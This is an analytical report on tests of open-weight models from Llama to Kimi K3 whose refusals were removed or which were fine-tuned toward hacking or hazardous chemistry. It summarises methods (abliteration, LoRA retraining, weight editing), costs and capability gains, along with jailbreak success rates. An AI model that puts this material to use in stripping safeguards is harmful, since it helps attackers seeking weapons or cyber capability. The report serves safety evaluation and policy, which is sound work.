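In their 2026 evaluations of Chinese models, CAISI and UK AISI reported no tests of modified copies. Smaller groups outside government have run such tests on versions of Llama, Qwen and Kimi. Most of these groups only removed the models' refusals, and they found the models kept nearly all their knowledge. Two teams trained open-weight models in hacking or hazardous chemistry, and both raised the models' scores.

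### Ten models with and without their refusals

The broadest comparison comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the refusals from five Llama 3 models and five Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They published their software so that developers could make the same comparison before a release, since nothing Meta or Alibaba had disclosed suggested that either company did so. They also wrote in July 2025 that DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation of R1. DeepSeek's report in *Nature* came out two months later, but it covered only unmodified models.

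The team first measured compliance by asking each model 1,111 harmful questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Another AI model judged whether the answers complied. To measure knowledge, the team used WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Meta later ran on Muse Glimmer. Models rarely refuse WMDP questions because the wording is harmless. The researchers also recorded which of the four options each model rated most probable, so that refusals would not lower its score.

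As released, the Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the biological weapons questions, compared with up to 95% after modification. On WMDP's biology questions, accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model. Removing the refusals barely changed those scores, and the Qwen models followed the same pattern. The safety training had made the models more likely to refuse but had not reduced their knowledge.

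Dombrowski and colleagues then multiplied compliance by accuracy to estimate how much dangerous help each model would give. The table applies their formula to the smallest and largest Llama, assuming for simplicity that both comply 5% of the time as released and 95% once modified. The last row shows a hypothetical model that guesses every answer.

| | Accuracy on WMDP biology | Estimate as shipped | Estimate after modification |
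|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Invented model that guesses | 25% | 0.01 | 0.24 |

As shipped, the largest Llama looks almost as harmless as the smallest, although it knows far more about biology.

The last row shows a flaw in the formula, because a model that can only guess still scores 0.24 after modification by picking the right option a quarter of the time. The formula also assumes that a model is equally accurate on dangerous and harmless questions, which Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge could overstate the danger.

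Their main conclusion, that the gap between shipped and modified copies widens as models get bigger, is also less surprising than it sounds. If models of every size refuse harmful requests before modification and stop refusing afterwards, the gap will grow because bigger models know more. But the widening gap still means that a shipped model's refusal rate becomes a worse guide to misuse as developers release more capable models.

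### What an attacker gives up

Removing a model's refusals is much less useful to attackers if it also badly damages the model. Dombrowski and colleagues checked for such damage with 100 harmless trivia questions. Retraining the Llama models to remove their refusals typically lowered their scores by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in the larger models. Editing the weights directly caused almost no loss, so attackers could choose that method and keep nearly all of the model's performance, at least on trivia.

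Researchers had found much the same with Llama 2. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) retrained Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model solely to remove its refusals. The modified copy refused 5 of 520 questions, or about 1%, and kept its general abilities, as measured by two benchmarks. The paper appeared three months after Meta released the model. Its results help explain why critics had so little confidence in Llama's safeguards.

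A modified copy can differ from the original in less obvious ways. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, studied copies of Qwen3-30B and Google's Gemma 4 whose refusals a third party had removed by abliteration. He had the original and modified models predict whether 60 Polish shares would rise or fall each week, 21,600 predictions in all. None of the models refused this task, so any difference between an original and its modified copy had to be a side effect of the editing.

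Both modified models followed instructions about as well as the originals, but they became more optimistic. Qwen predicted a rise 7.4 percentage points more often, and Gemma 12.2 points more often. Qwen also became more confident in its predictions, while Gemma became slightly less so. Neither the originals nor the modified copies had any skill at picking shares. The paper is a draft by one independent researcher, covers only 18 weeks of trading, and tests predictions about share prices, which are very different from questions about weapons. Still, someone who relied on a modified model to judge whether a plan would work might get a more optimistic answer than the original would have given.

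Other testers can learn from Fafuła's mistakes. The modified copy of Gemma came with an outdated formatting file that garbled his instructions, so he threw out those results and reran the test. He also abandoned a pilot study because its two models had been compressed with different software, and his cleaner experiment overturned the pilot's main finding. Testers who download a stripped model instead of making one may therefore be measuring the effects of someone else's packaging errors.

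### Removing refusals from Kimi K2

Most of these models are small by current standards, but in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) studied cybersecurity refusals in models including Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. They wanted a model that would help with security work without losing its other limits, since this would be useful to companies building defensive tools, and they report that such a targeted change is possible. They published their findings but withheld the modified weights, while noting that uncensored versions of leading models are easy to find on Hugging Face.

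This weakens the argument that size alone protects a model's refusals. A copy described as "without refusals" might help with any hacking request but still decline to discuss a pathogen, so an assessor who tests a modified copy needs to report which refusals are gone.

Removing Kimi's refusals may not matter much to a hacker, since the later Kimi K3 attempted exploits and attacks without modification. The study of Kimi K2 was about cybersecurity, so it doesn't show how much a modified copy could help someone make a biological weapon.

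### Stripped models that anyone can download

An attacker may not need to modify a model, because other people already share models stripped of their safeguards. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports a pilot that included two such models, run by Tech Against Terrorism, which Hadley directs. The testers sent 27 models single-message requests for help with terrorism, without jailbreaks or follow-ups, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Across all the models, 57% of the answers were full refusals. The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

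With roughly 90 answers per model, the difference between 89% and 100% is about ten answers. Both figures confirm that the refusals were gone, but they don't show whether the modified models had more or less knowledge than the originals.

The pilot also tried to measure whether the answers went beyond public information. For each request, the testers used equivalent web searches to collect what a competent person could have found in a similar time, then graded what the model added. They found that 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what was available online. The web searches are a better baseline than most refusal tests have, and the result is evidence against the argument that a model adds nothing beyond what a search engine provides.

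But "at least one" means a single marked answer is enough to count a model, so grading errors could add many models to the total. Suppose each model answers 30 such requests and the graders wrongly mark 2% of the answers as exceeding public information. A model that never exceeds public information would then have a 45% chance of at least one wrong mark, and about 12 of 27 such models would be counted by mistake. The share of answers marked this way would be more informative than the number of models. The method also judges the text of an answer, whereas Meta's uplift studies tested what people did with a model's help.

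Hadley wants developers to try removing their own models' refusals before release and to publish the results. He writes that his organisation knows of no major open-weight release with such a test, but this overlooks OpenAI's work on gpt-oss. His proposal is sensible, but Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the test would rarely produce a surprise. A developer would learn more by testing how capable the model is once its refusals are removed, because that result could be reassuring or alarming.

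### Training a model to be more dangerous

Casper and colleagues also cite variants that people have fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. To estimate what such a variant could do, a tester has to make the model better at those tasks as well as remove its refusals, which few outside teams have tried.

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, a team led from Princeton University, tested how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with less than $36 of computing. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, and 36 puzzles from a hacking competition for high-school students. In a single attempt, the agent solved 58% of the puzzles on average. The best approach within the budget solved over 40% more, equivalent to at least 29 puzzles instead of 21.

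Part of the improvement comes from a difference in scoring. The agent gets one attempt at each puzzle in the baseline, but for the improved score, a puzzle counts as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Wei and colleagues also found smaller gains for an attacker who gets only one try.

Better prompting worked best, and anyone can do it without changing the weights. Training the model on hacking also helped, and one trained copy consistently beat the original on puzzles it had not seen. But longer training made the model's solutions less varied, which lowered its chance of success when it had many attempts.

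These results fit OpenAI's finding that extra training did little to improve gpt-oss's performance in cybersecurity. They suggest that a tester could measure much of the hacking risk by giving the released model many attempts and good prompts. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number and length of attempts until scores stop improving, and showing that they have. By that standard, a score from a fixed budget, like those CAISI publishes, is incomplete.

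*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) tested how far fine-tuning could raise open-weight models' ability in hazardous chemical synthesis and processing. Fine-tuning closed about 40% of the gap between the original models and an unrestricted frontier model. As a hypothetical example, if the original model scored 20 and the frontier model 70, the fine-tuned model would score about 40.

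The percentage of a gap that training closes doesn't show how dangerous the trained model is in absolute terms, since closing 40% could take a model from useless to poor or from competent to expert. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with the developers of open-weight models. But the study is also unflattering to companies like Anthropic, because it concludes that their safeguards on individual answers don't prevent this kind of misuse.

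The team found that the gain increased with the capability of the frontier model involved and with the amount of training data. Even a correct measurement of the worst case before release can therefore become outdated. A developer could fine-tune its model, find that the result stays below the danger threshold, and publish the weights. If better frontier models become available, others could use them to train the same weights to a higher level a year later.

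### Small budgets and late results

Outside researchers usually have far less computing power than a large developer. FAR.AI used Nvidia's advanced H100 chips, and on one server with eight of them, its toolkit can remove the refusals from models of up to about 300 billion parameters. The team needed a separate workaround for Llama 405B and could apply only one of its two methods to that model. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is more than nine times the limit.

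Researchers often test a smaller, related model instead of the one people are worried about. *Illusory Safety* (2025), an earlier FAR.AI study, describes fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. The researchers tested the full 671-billion-parameter R1 only with jailbreaks and left its fine-tuning for a later paper. The smaller model was worth testing because DeepSeek's safety report gave no results for it, but testing it can't replace testing the full R1.

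A small budget matters more when a test fails to make a model more dangerous than when it succeeds. When a team raises a model's hacking score for $36, a criminal group can presumably do at least as well. But a small team's failure is weak evidence of what a government or a well-funded laboratory could achieve. OpenAI's better-funded experiment on gpt-oss was more informative on this point.

Biology is also difficult to test because the most useful tests are too dangerous to publish. Dombrowski and colleagues wanted to use realistic requests from attackers, each paired with an expert's correct answer. They knew of no such collection and thought that publishing one could be a security risk, so they used WMDP. On the biology questions, Kimi K3 scored only about four points higher in Meta's test than a Llama model released two years earlier scored in FAR.AI's. The two organisations may have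 run the test differently, but the scores are too close to show how much better models have become at helping in a laboratory.

Researchers can partly overcome restricted access to a test by asking its holder to run it for them. Wallace and colleagues did so for gpt-oss, using four tests from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio before and after the biology training. An academic group would need the same cooperation and enough computing power to make the modified model.

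Modifying a model also takes time. FAR.AI published its results for Llama 3.1 a year after Meta released the model, and the study of Kimi K2 took about as long to appear. Tests that rely only on prompts are much quicker. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported results for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May, within weeks of its release. The model refused every direct harmful request, but 98–100% of the researchers' jailbreaks worked. The public therefore tends to learn how easily prompts can make a model misbehave long before it learns what a modified copy can do, if it ever does.

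Late results are still useful because the weights stay in circulation. A finding about Llama 3.1 remains true of every copy, whereas a closed model may have changed or disappeared by the time a study comes out.

### Replies from developers

Some outside audits come from one person or a very small group, and a reply from the developer could help readers judge them. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 as Moonshot hosts it with the published weights running on another company's servers. Moonshot's hosted version reasoned before answering and had a filter, while the other version had neither, so a difference in results could come from either the reasoning or the filter. Moonshot could help explain such a difference. On 6 August, Agarwal asked the company for a response, which was still pending when the audit was published on 10 August.

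Four days is a short time for a company to check an audit that ranges from honesty to jailbreaks. Struppek and colleagues report no reply from DeepSeek either. FAR.AI's policy is to tell developers about weaknesses they can still patch and to share those nobody can patch with the wider community. Weaknesses in weights that people have already downloaded belong in the second group.

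## The same models under different assessments

Two assessments of the same open-weight model are hard to compare because each tester chooses which version to test, in which fields, and against which other models. The table shows thirteen releases side by side, including three for contrast: OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 4, and Mistral Large 4 from the French developer Mistral.

"Not done" means the tester says it didn't run the test. "Not found" means the assessments discussed in earlier sections don't mention such a test, though someone may have run one. "Not checked" means the entry is still open and shouldn't count for or against the developer.

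| Release | Developer's published tests | Who tested a modified variant | Government test | Timing of results | Fields covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Uplift studies, phishing simulation, hacking agent | Meta (phishing only); FAR.AI (refusals removed) | Not found | Meta: around release; FAR.AI: a year later | Cyber, chemical, biological |
| Llama 4 | Model card without scores | Not found | Not found | At release | Cyber, chemical, biological |
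| Muse Glimmer | Chemical and biological benchmarks; other ratings inferred | Not found | Not found | At release | Chemical, biological |
| Muse Spark Open | Announcement that it met Meta's thresholds; model card not checked | Not checked | Not found | At release, full report to follow | Not checked |
| DeepSeek R1 | Refusals and jailbreaks, with and without filters | FAR.AI (smaller imitation of R1 only) | CAISI | Both about eight months after release | Refusals, cyber, hijacking, censorship |
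| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None in the technical report; later paid for Concordia AI's assessment | Not found | CAISI, UK AISI | May, July and November 2026, after an April release | Governments: cyber, general ability; Concordia AI: five areas including biology |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Not checked | Not checked | Not found | August 2026 (Meta) | Chemical, biological (tested by Meta) |
| Kimi K2.5 | Not checked | Not checked | Not found | April 2026 (Meta) | Refusals in biology (tested by Meta) |
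| Kimi K3 | Not checked | Not found | UK AISI and CAISI | Four days before the deadline for releasing the weights | Cyber; chemical and biological (tested by Meta) |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability; nothing on cyber or safeguards | Not done by CAISI; not found elsewhere | CAISI, UK AISI | A month after release | Cyber, hijacking, refusals in biology |
| gpt-oss | Malicious fine-tuning | OpenAI | CAISI, as a comparison model | OpenAI: before release; CAISI: the month after | Cyber, biological |
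| Gemma 4 31B | Not checked | Fafuła (share prices only) | Not checked | August 2026 (Meta) | Chemical, biological (tested by Meta) |
| Mistral Large 4 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

"Not done" appears only once because testers rarely list what they left out. CAISI did so for GLM-5.2, which is more useful to a reader than saying nothing, as testers did for most of the other entries.

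Kimi K3 is the only model in the table for which governments published results before the weights came out. The governments tested its hacking ability but not its knowledge of biology. Its biology scores come from a competitor, Meta, which tested Kimi K3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 for comparison with Muse Glimmer. Meta had an interest in the result, because Muse Glimmer seems to add less to what is already available if rival models know more about biology.

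Gemma 4 shows why a model's behaviour is a poor guide to its ability. Of the three similar-sized models, it had the highest score on four of Meta's six chemical and biological tests, the results an attacker would care about. It also did best on two measures of behaviour that would matter to a company choosing an assistant. Hijacking attacks succeeded against it 25.6% of the time, compared with 28.4% for Glimmer and 40.3% for Qwen3.6, and it was the least likely to share personal information inappropriately.

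Meta says that Muse Spark Open met the release thresholds in the company's framework and that extra safety training gave it "strong safeguards". The announcement doesn't mention testing a fine-tuned copy. On the same day, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) offered software for fine-tuning the model and training it by reinforcement learning. Meta also says that the whole model fits on two high-end Mac Studio desktop computers. Tse and colleagues expected the computing needs of the largest models to limit misuse mainly to well-resourced actors. That barrier is now fairly low for someone who only wants to run Muse Spark Open, although retraining it would take much more computing power.

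OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is the only developer test in the table that used a copy fine-tuned for dangerous work. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that OpenAI delayed the release in July 2025 to do more safety testing, but objects that the company judged the result by its own framework and without outside oversight. METR reviewed the method but had no power to stop the release. Users have since published hundreds of copies of gpt-oss with the refusals removed, so OpenAI was right to test a version without them.

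### Why DeepSeek V4 Pro has three different lags

DeepSeek V4 Pro was two, five or eight months behind the best American models at release, depending on whose tests are used. CAISI inferred the two-month gap from the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, on which V4 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. DeepSeek itself estimated a larger gap of three to six months in reasoning. The gap was eight months on CAISI's own tests and five months on UK AISI's short hacking tasks.

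CAISI points to three tests on which V4 did worse, all missing from DeepSeek's report. Two are not public: a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language. The third, CTF-Archive-Diamond, is a public set of 285 hacking puzzles.

A rough way to measure how much these three tests matter, using CAISI's published scores, is to subtract Opus 4.6's score from V4's on each of the nine tests, average the differences within each of the five fields, and then average the five field averages.

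| Tests included | V4 compared with Opus 4.6, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All nine | −7.7 |
| Without hacking | −6.1 |
| Without the two non-public tests | −4.0 |
| Without hacking or the non-public tests | −0.6 |

Without the three tests, the two models score about the same, as DeepSeek's own benchmarks suggest. The non-public tests account for between half and 70% of the deficit, depending on whether you remove them before or after the hacking test. The hacking test accounts for most of the rest. These shares are approximate because CAISI's actual method is more complex and also uses older benchmarks.

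Weighting explains part of this. The abstract puzzles were the only test V4 took in their field, so they alone make up a fifth of the average. Mathematics also makes up a fifth, but V4, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 all scored above 90% on all three mathematics tests, so their scores there can't differ by much. A developer that mostly reports tests on which all the models score this high will appear to have caught up.

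The reason V4 does worse on non-public tests is less clear. Its training data may have included the public test questions, or others very like them, which would have inflated its public scores. The two software tests fit this explanation. V4 was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified but 16 points behind on PortBench, which it can't have seen.

However, V4 also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which are public. It may be weaker at long or unfamiliar tasks, and the tests DeepSeek left out may contain more of these. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, leans towards this view. He thinks open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones, and he sees their longer lag on UK AISI's cyber ranges as an example. Anthropic competes with these models, but the explanation fits both CAISI's and AISI's results.

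Measurement error can't account for the difference between two months and eight. V4 scored 800 points on CAISI's ability scale, about the same as GPT-5 from August 2025. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 999. If the frontier rose steadily between those dates, it gained about 33 points a month. The margin of error on V4's score is 28 points, or less than a month of progress at that rate.

The difference between CAISI's eight-month lag and AISI's five-month lag has other causes, more likely the choice of reference model than the range of tests. CAISI matched V4 to GPT-5, which is three months older than Opus 4.5, the model AISI matched it to. AISI tested only hacking, which should have made its lag longer, because hacking was one of V4's weaker fields in CAISI's tests.

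Token budgets and numbers of attempts also differed between testers, which could have affected V4's scores. Each tester, however, gave the closed models the same allowance as V4.

The two-month figure is the least useful for judging misuse, because the benchmarks behind it don't include hacking. AISI's two figures for the lag in hacking, five months on short tasks and more than seven on the long cyber range, are more useful.

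### GLM-5.2's coding claim and its hacking results

Z.ai made a stronger claim for GLM-5.2 than DeepSeek did for V4. CAISI quotes the company as calling GLM-5.2 the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks and placing it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 "under similar token consumption". CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, broadly defined to include hacking, but found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

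The table combines scores from CAISI's reports on V4 and GLM-5.2. GPT-5.5 has nearly the same scores in both reports, so the comparison should be fair.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public software repairs) | 75% | 74% | 79% | 87% |
| PortBench (non-public software test) | 42% | 44% | 60% | 61% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (public hacking puzzles) | 39% | 32% | 46% | 48% |

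None of these scores puts GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. It scored 12 points below Opus 4.8 even on the public software test, and its scores on both software tests matched V4's within the margin of error.

Z.ai's claim may still be accurate as narrowly worded. Its "standard coding benchmarks" may not include the ones CAISI used. The phrase about token consumption also matters, because a model that gains more from extra reasoning will look worse if it is limited to the number of tokens its rival uses. Opus 4.8 could match GLM-5.2 at a modest token budget and outperform it at a large one. An attacker who can afford the large budget would care more about how the models compare there.

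In CAISI's figures, the gap between public and non-public scores isn't unique to Chinese models. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified, but only 1 point higher on the non-public PortBench. Anthropic's public scores may also overstate its models' abilities, or the two tests may measure different skills. The same pattern in GLM-5.2 and V4 therefore doesn't prove that their developers trained on the answers.

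Z.ai published no hacking results for GLM-5.2, according to CAISI, so outsiders had no developer's claim to check. CAISI found the model similar to Opus 4.6, and AISI found the same on its short tasks. Because the institutes used different tasks, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

"Similar" allows for some difference, though. GLM-5.2 scored about 7 points lower than Opus 4.6 on the hacking puzzles in the table. CAISI's overall hacking scale combines these puzzles with ExploitBench and two older tests, and the margins of error are wide enough for the two models to be rated as similar.

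These results show that a model's coding ability is an unreliable guide to its hacking ability. A reader would have expected GLM-5.2 to hack better than Opus 4.6 based on Z.ai's claim, but much worse based on PortBench. In the governments' hacking tests, the two models did about equally well, except on the long cyber range, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5. Meta made a related inference when it based Muse Glimmer's cyber rating on the model's lower general ability.

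### Where a modified copy would change the result

Removing a model's refusals helps an attacker only if the model refuses things the attacker wants. GLM-5.2 and V4 refused few or no hacking tasks when they worked as agents, and UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards were no obstacle either. These models' scores as shipped should therefore be close to those of copies without refusals. GLM-5.2 did refuse most openly malicious chat requests, but an attacker can avoid those refusals by not mentioning the malicious purpose.

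There is little evidence on how much further training can improve a model's hacking ability. Such training made little difference to gpt-oss, while Wei and colleagues got a small but consistent gain from a Qwen model. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 some of the help an attacker might add, including automatic reminders during ExploitBench and up to 300 messages per task. A government test of a copy trained for hacking would still be worthwhile, especially for a model like Kimi K3 that is already close to completing attacks reliably enough to be useful to an attacker.

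Under Dombrowski and colleagues' formula, compliance multiplied by accuracy, the missing test matters much more in biology than in hacking. In the hacking tests, compliance was already close to 1, so the governments were measuring ability almost directly. In biology, CAISI measured GLM-5.2's compliance but not its accuracy.

CAISI's biology test can't distinguish between a model whose answers are mostly wrong and one whose answers are mostly accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 40% of dangerous biology questions as released, and that an attacker raises this to nearly 100% by removing its refusals. If 10% of its answers are accurate, the share of questions it answers accurately rises from 4% to nearly 10%, and it is still a poor source of help. If 80% are accurate, the share rises from 32% to nearly 80%, which makes it a very good source.

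| | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals by recent open models as shipped | Few in agent tasks | Some, varying by model |
| Dangerous ability in public government reports | Measured | Not measured |
| Likely effect of removing refusals | Small | Large for compliance, unknown for useful help |
| Effect of further training in published experiments | Little for gpt-oss, a small gain for Qwen2.5-Coder | Large for gpt-oss |

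A government tester could fill part of this gap without modifying the model. Models rarely refuse hard biology questions that are worded innocently, so the tester could measure the released model's accuracy on them and assume it would comply with every request. The result would be a reasonable estimate for a copy with its refusals removed, if removing them did little damage to the model's abilities. It would still leave out anything further training could add, which the tester could measure only on a fine-tuned copy.

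The gap is most worrying for Kimi K3. In Meta's tests, it scored higher than Muse Spark 1.0 in molecular biology and on human pathogens, and slightly lower in virology. Meta had rated Muse Spark high risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards, partly because of its results on harder tests, which Meta has not reported for Kimi K3. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and remove its refusals, so these scores are a strong reason to find out whether it is equally dangerous, though they don't prove that it is without results from the harder tests.

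Muse Spark Open is the other obvious candidate, because Meta could not rule out high risk in biology when it assessed a predecessor, Muse Spark 1.1, without mitigations.

A government that keeps its biology questions and answers secret could still publish a rough comparison, such as whether a model did better or worse than trained biologists. OpenAI gave that much detail about gpt-oss. Until such a comparison is published, the reassuring hacking results can't be taken as a general verdict. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests.

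### What ratings of developers reward

Several organisations rate how well developers test and disclose. The broadest is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Institute staff gathered the evidence, mostly from public documents, and seven outside experts gave letter grades for the areas they knew. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six areas into an overall score, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

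The table gives the grades of the seven companies whose open-weight models appear in this comparison. The index does not cover Moonshot, the developer of Kimi.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
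| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- |

These grades rate companies rather than individual releases. The risk assessment grade covers each company's flagship model, which is closed for OpenAI and Google, so Google's C+ is weak evidence of how it tested Gemma 4. Mistral's last place is a poor sign for Mistral Large 4, but it doesn't show whether the company tested that model.

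The index scores companies on both their documents and their rigour. The risk assessment category comes closest to measuring rigour, because its six indicators cover tests a company has run, such as uplift studies and outside testing before release, though the indicator for elicitation measures how openly a company describes its methods. The information sharing category is mostly about documents. Five of its ten indicators cover whether a company has joined a voluntary scheme, endorsed a statement or completed the institute's own survey. Meta and Z.ai returned the survey, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

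Because of the weighting, DeepSeek would still be behind Meta even if it had carried out exemplary tests. If its risk assessment grade rose from F to A and nothing else changed, its overall score would go up by about 0.67, from 0.47 to 1.14. The overall grade is therefore a weak guide to how well a company tests its models, though the weighting may be fair in an index of how responsibly a company behaves, which also has to cover matters such as whistleblowers and military work.

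The one indicator that deals directly with fine-tuning measures whether a company prevents it from disabling the company's safeguards. A company with a closed model can do this by controlling the fine-tuning service, but nobody has found a lasting way to do it once the weights are public. The indicator therefore largely penalises the decision to publish them. A developer that fine-tuned its own model, found it harmless and published the results would do no better on this measure. None of the 37 indicators explicitly covers such a test, though a grader might give credit for one under elicitation.

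The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its graders find it difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose, and that the graders have to assume official reports are true. An F in risk assessment may mean that a company did no serious testing or that it didn't publish the results. For Chinese companies, the institute gave its graders background on local regulation to help them interpret missing documents, which reduces the bias, but the graders still lack any undisclosed results.

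The grades also went out of date quickly. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the release of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and both of Meta's open Muse models. It told DeepSeek to publish a full safety framework, and DeepSeek did so in December. By then, DeepSeek had also paid for Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro. The framework and the assessment might both raise DeepSeek's grade in the next edition, but only the assessment involved testing a model.

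Casper and colleagues' survey of ten technical reports used a narrower criterion: whether the report described a test of the model after tampering. Only OpenAI met it. This criterion is much closer to what an outsider needs to know about an open-weight release, and a company can't meet it by signing a pledge or writing a longer policy.

It still concerns what a report contains, and a yes-or-no answer hides large differences in quality. A developer that spent an afternoon editing out its model's refusals and asked it a few questions would pass, as OpenAI did after simulating an attacker with a budget in the millions, while a developer that ran a better experiment but kept it private would fail. To reward rigour, a rating would also have to depend on how much effort went into the modified copy, which dangerous abilities the developer measured in it, and whether anyone outside the company could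 check the scores.
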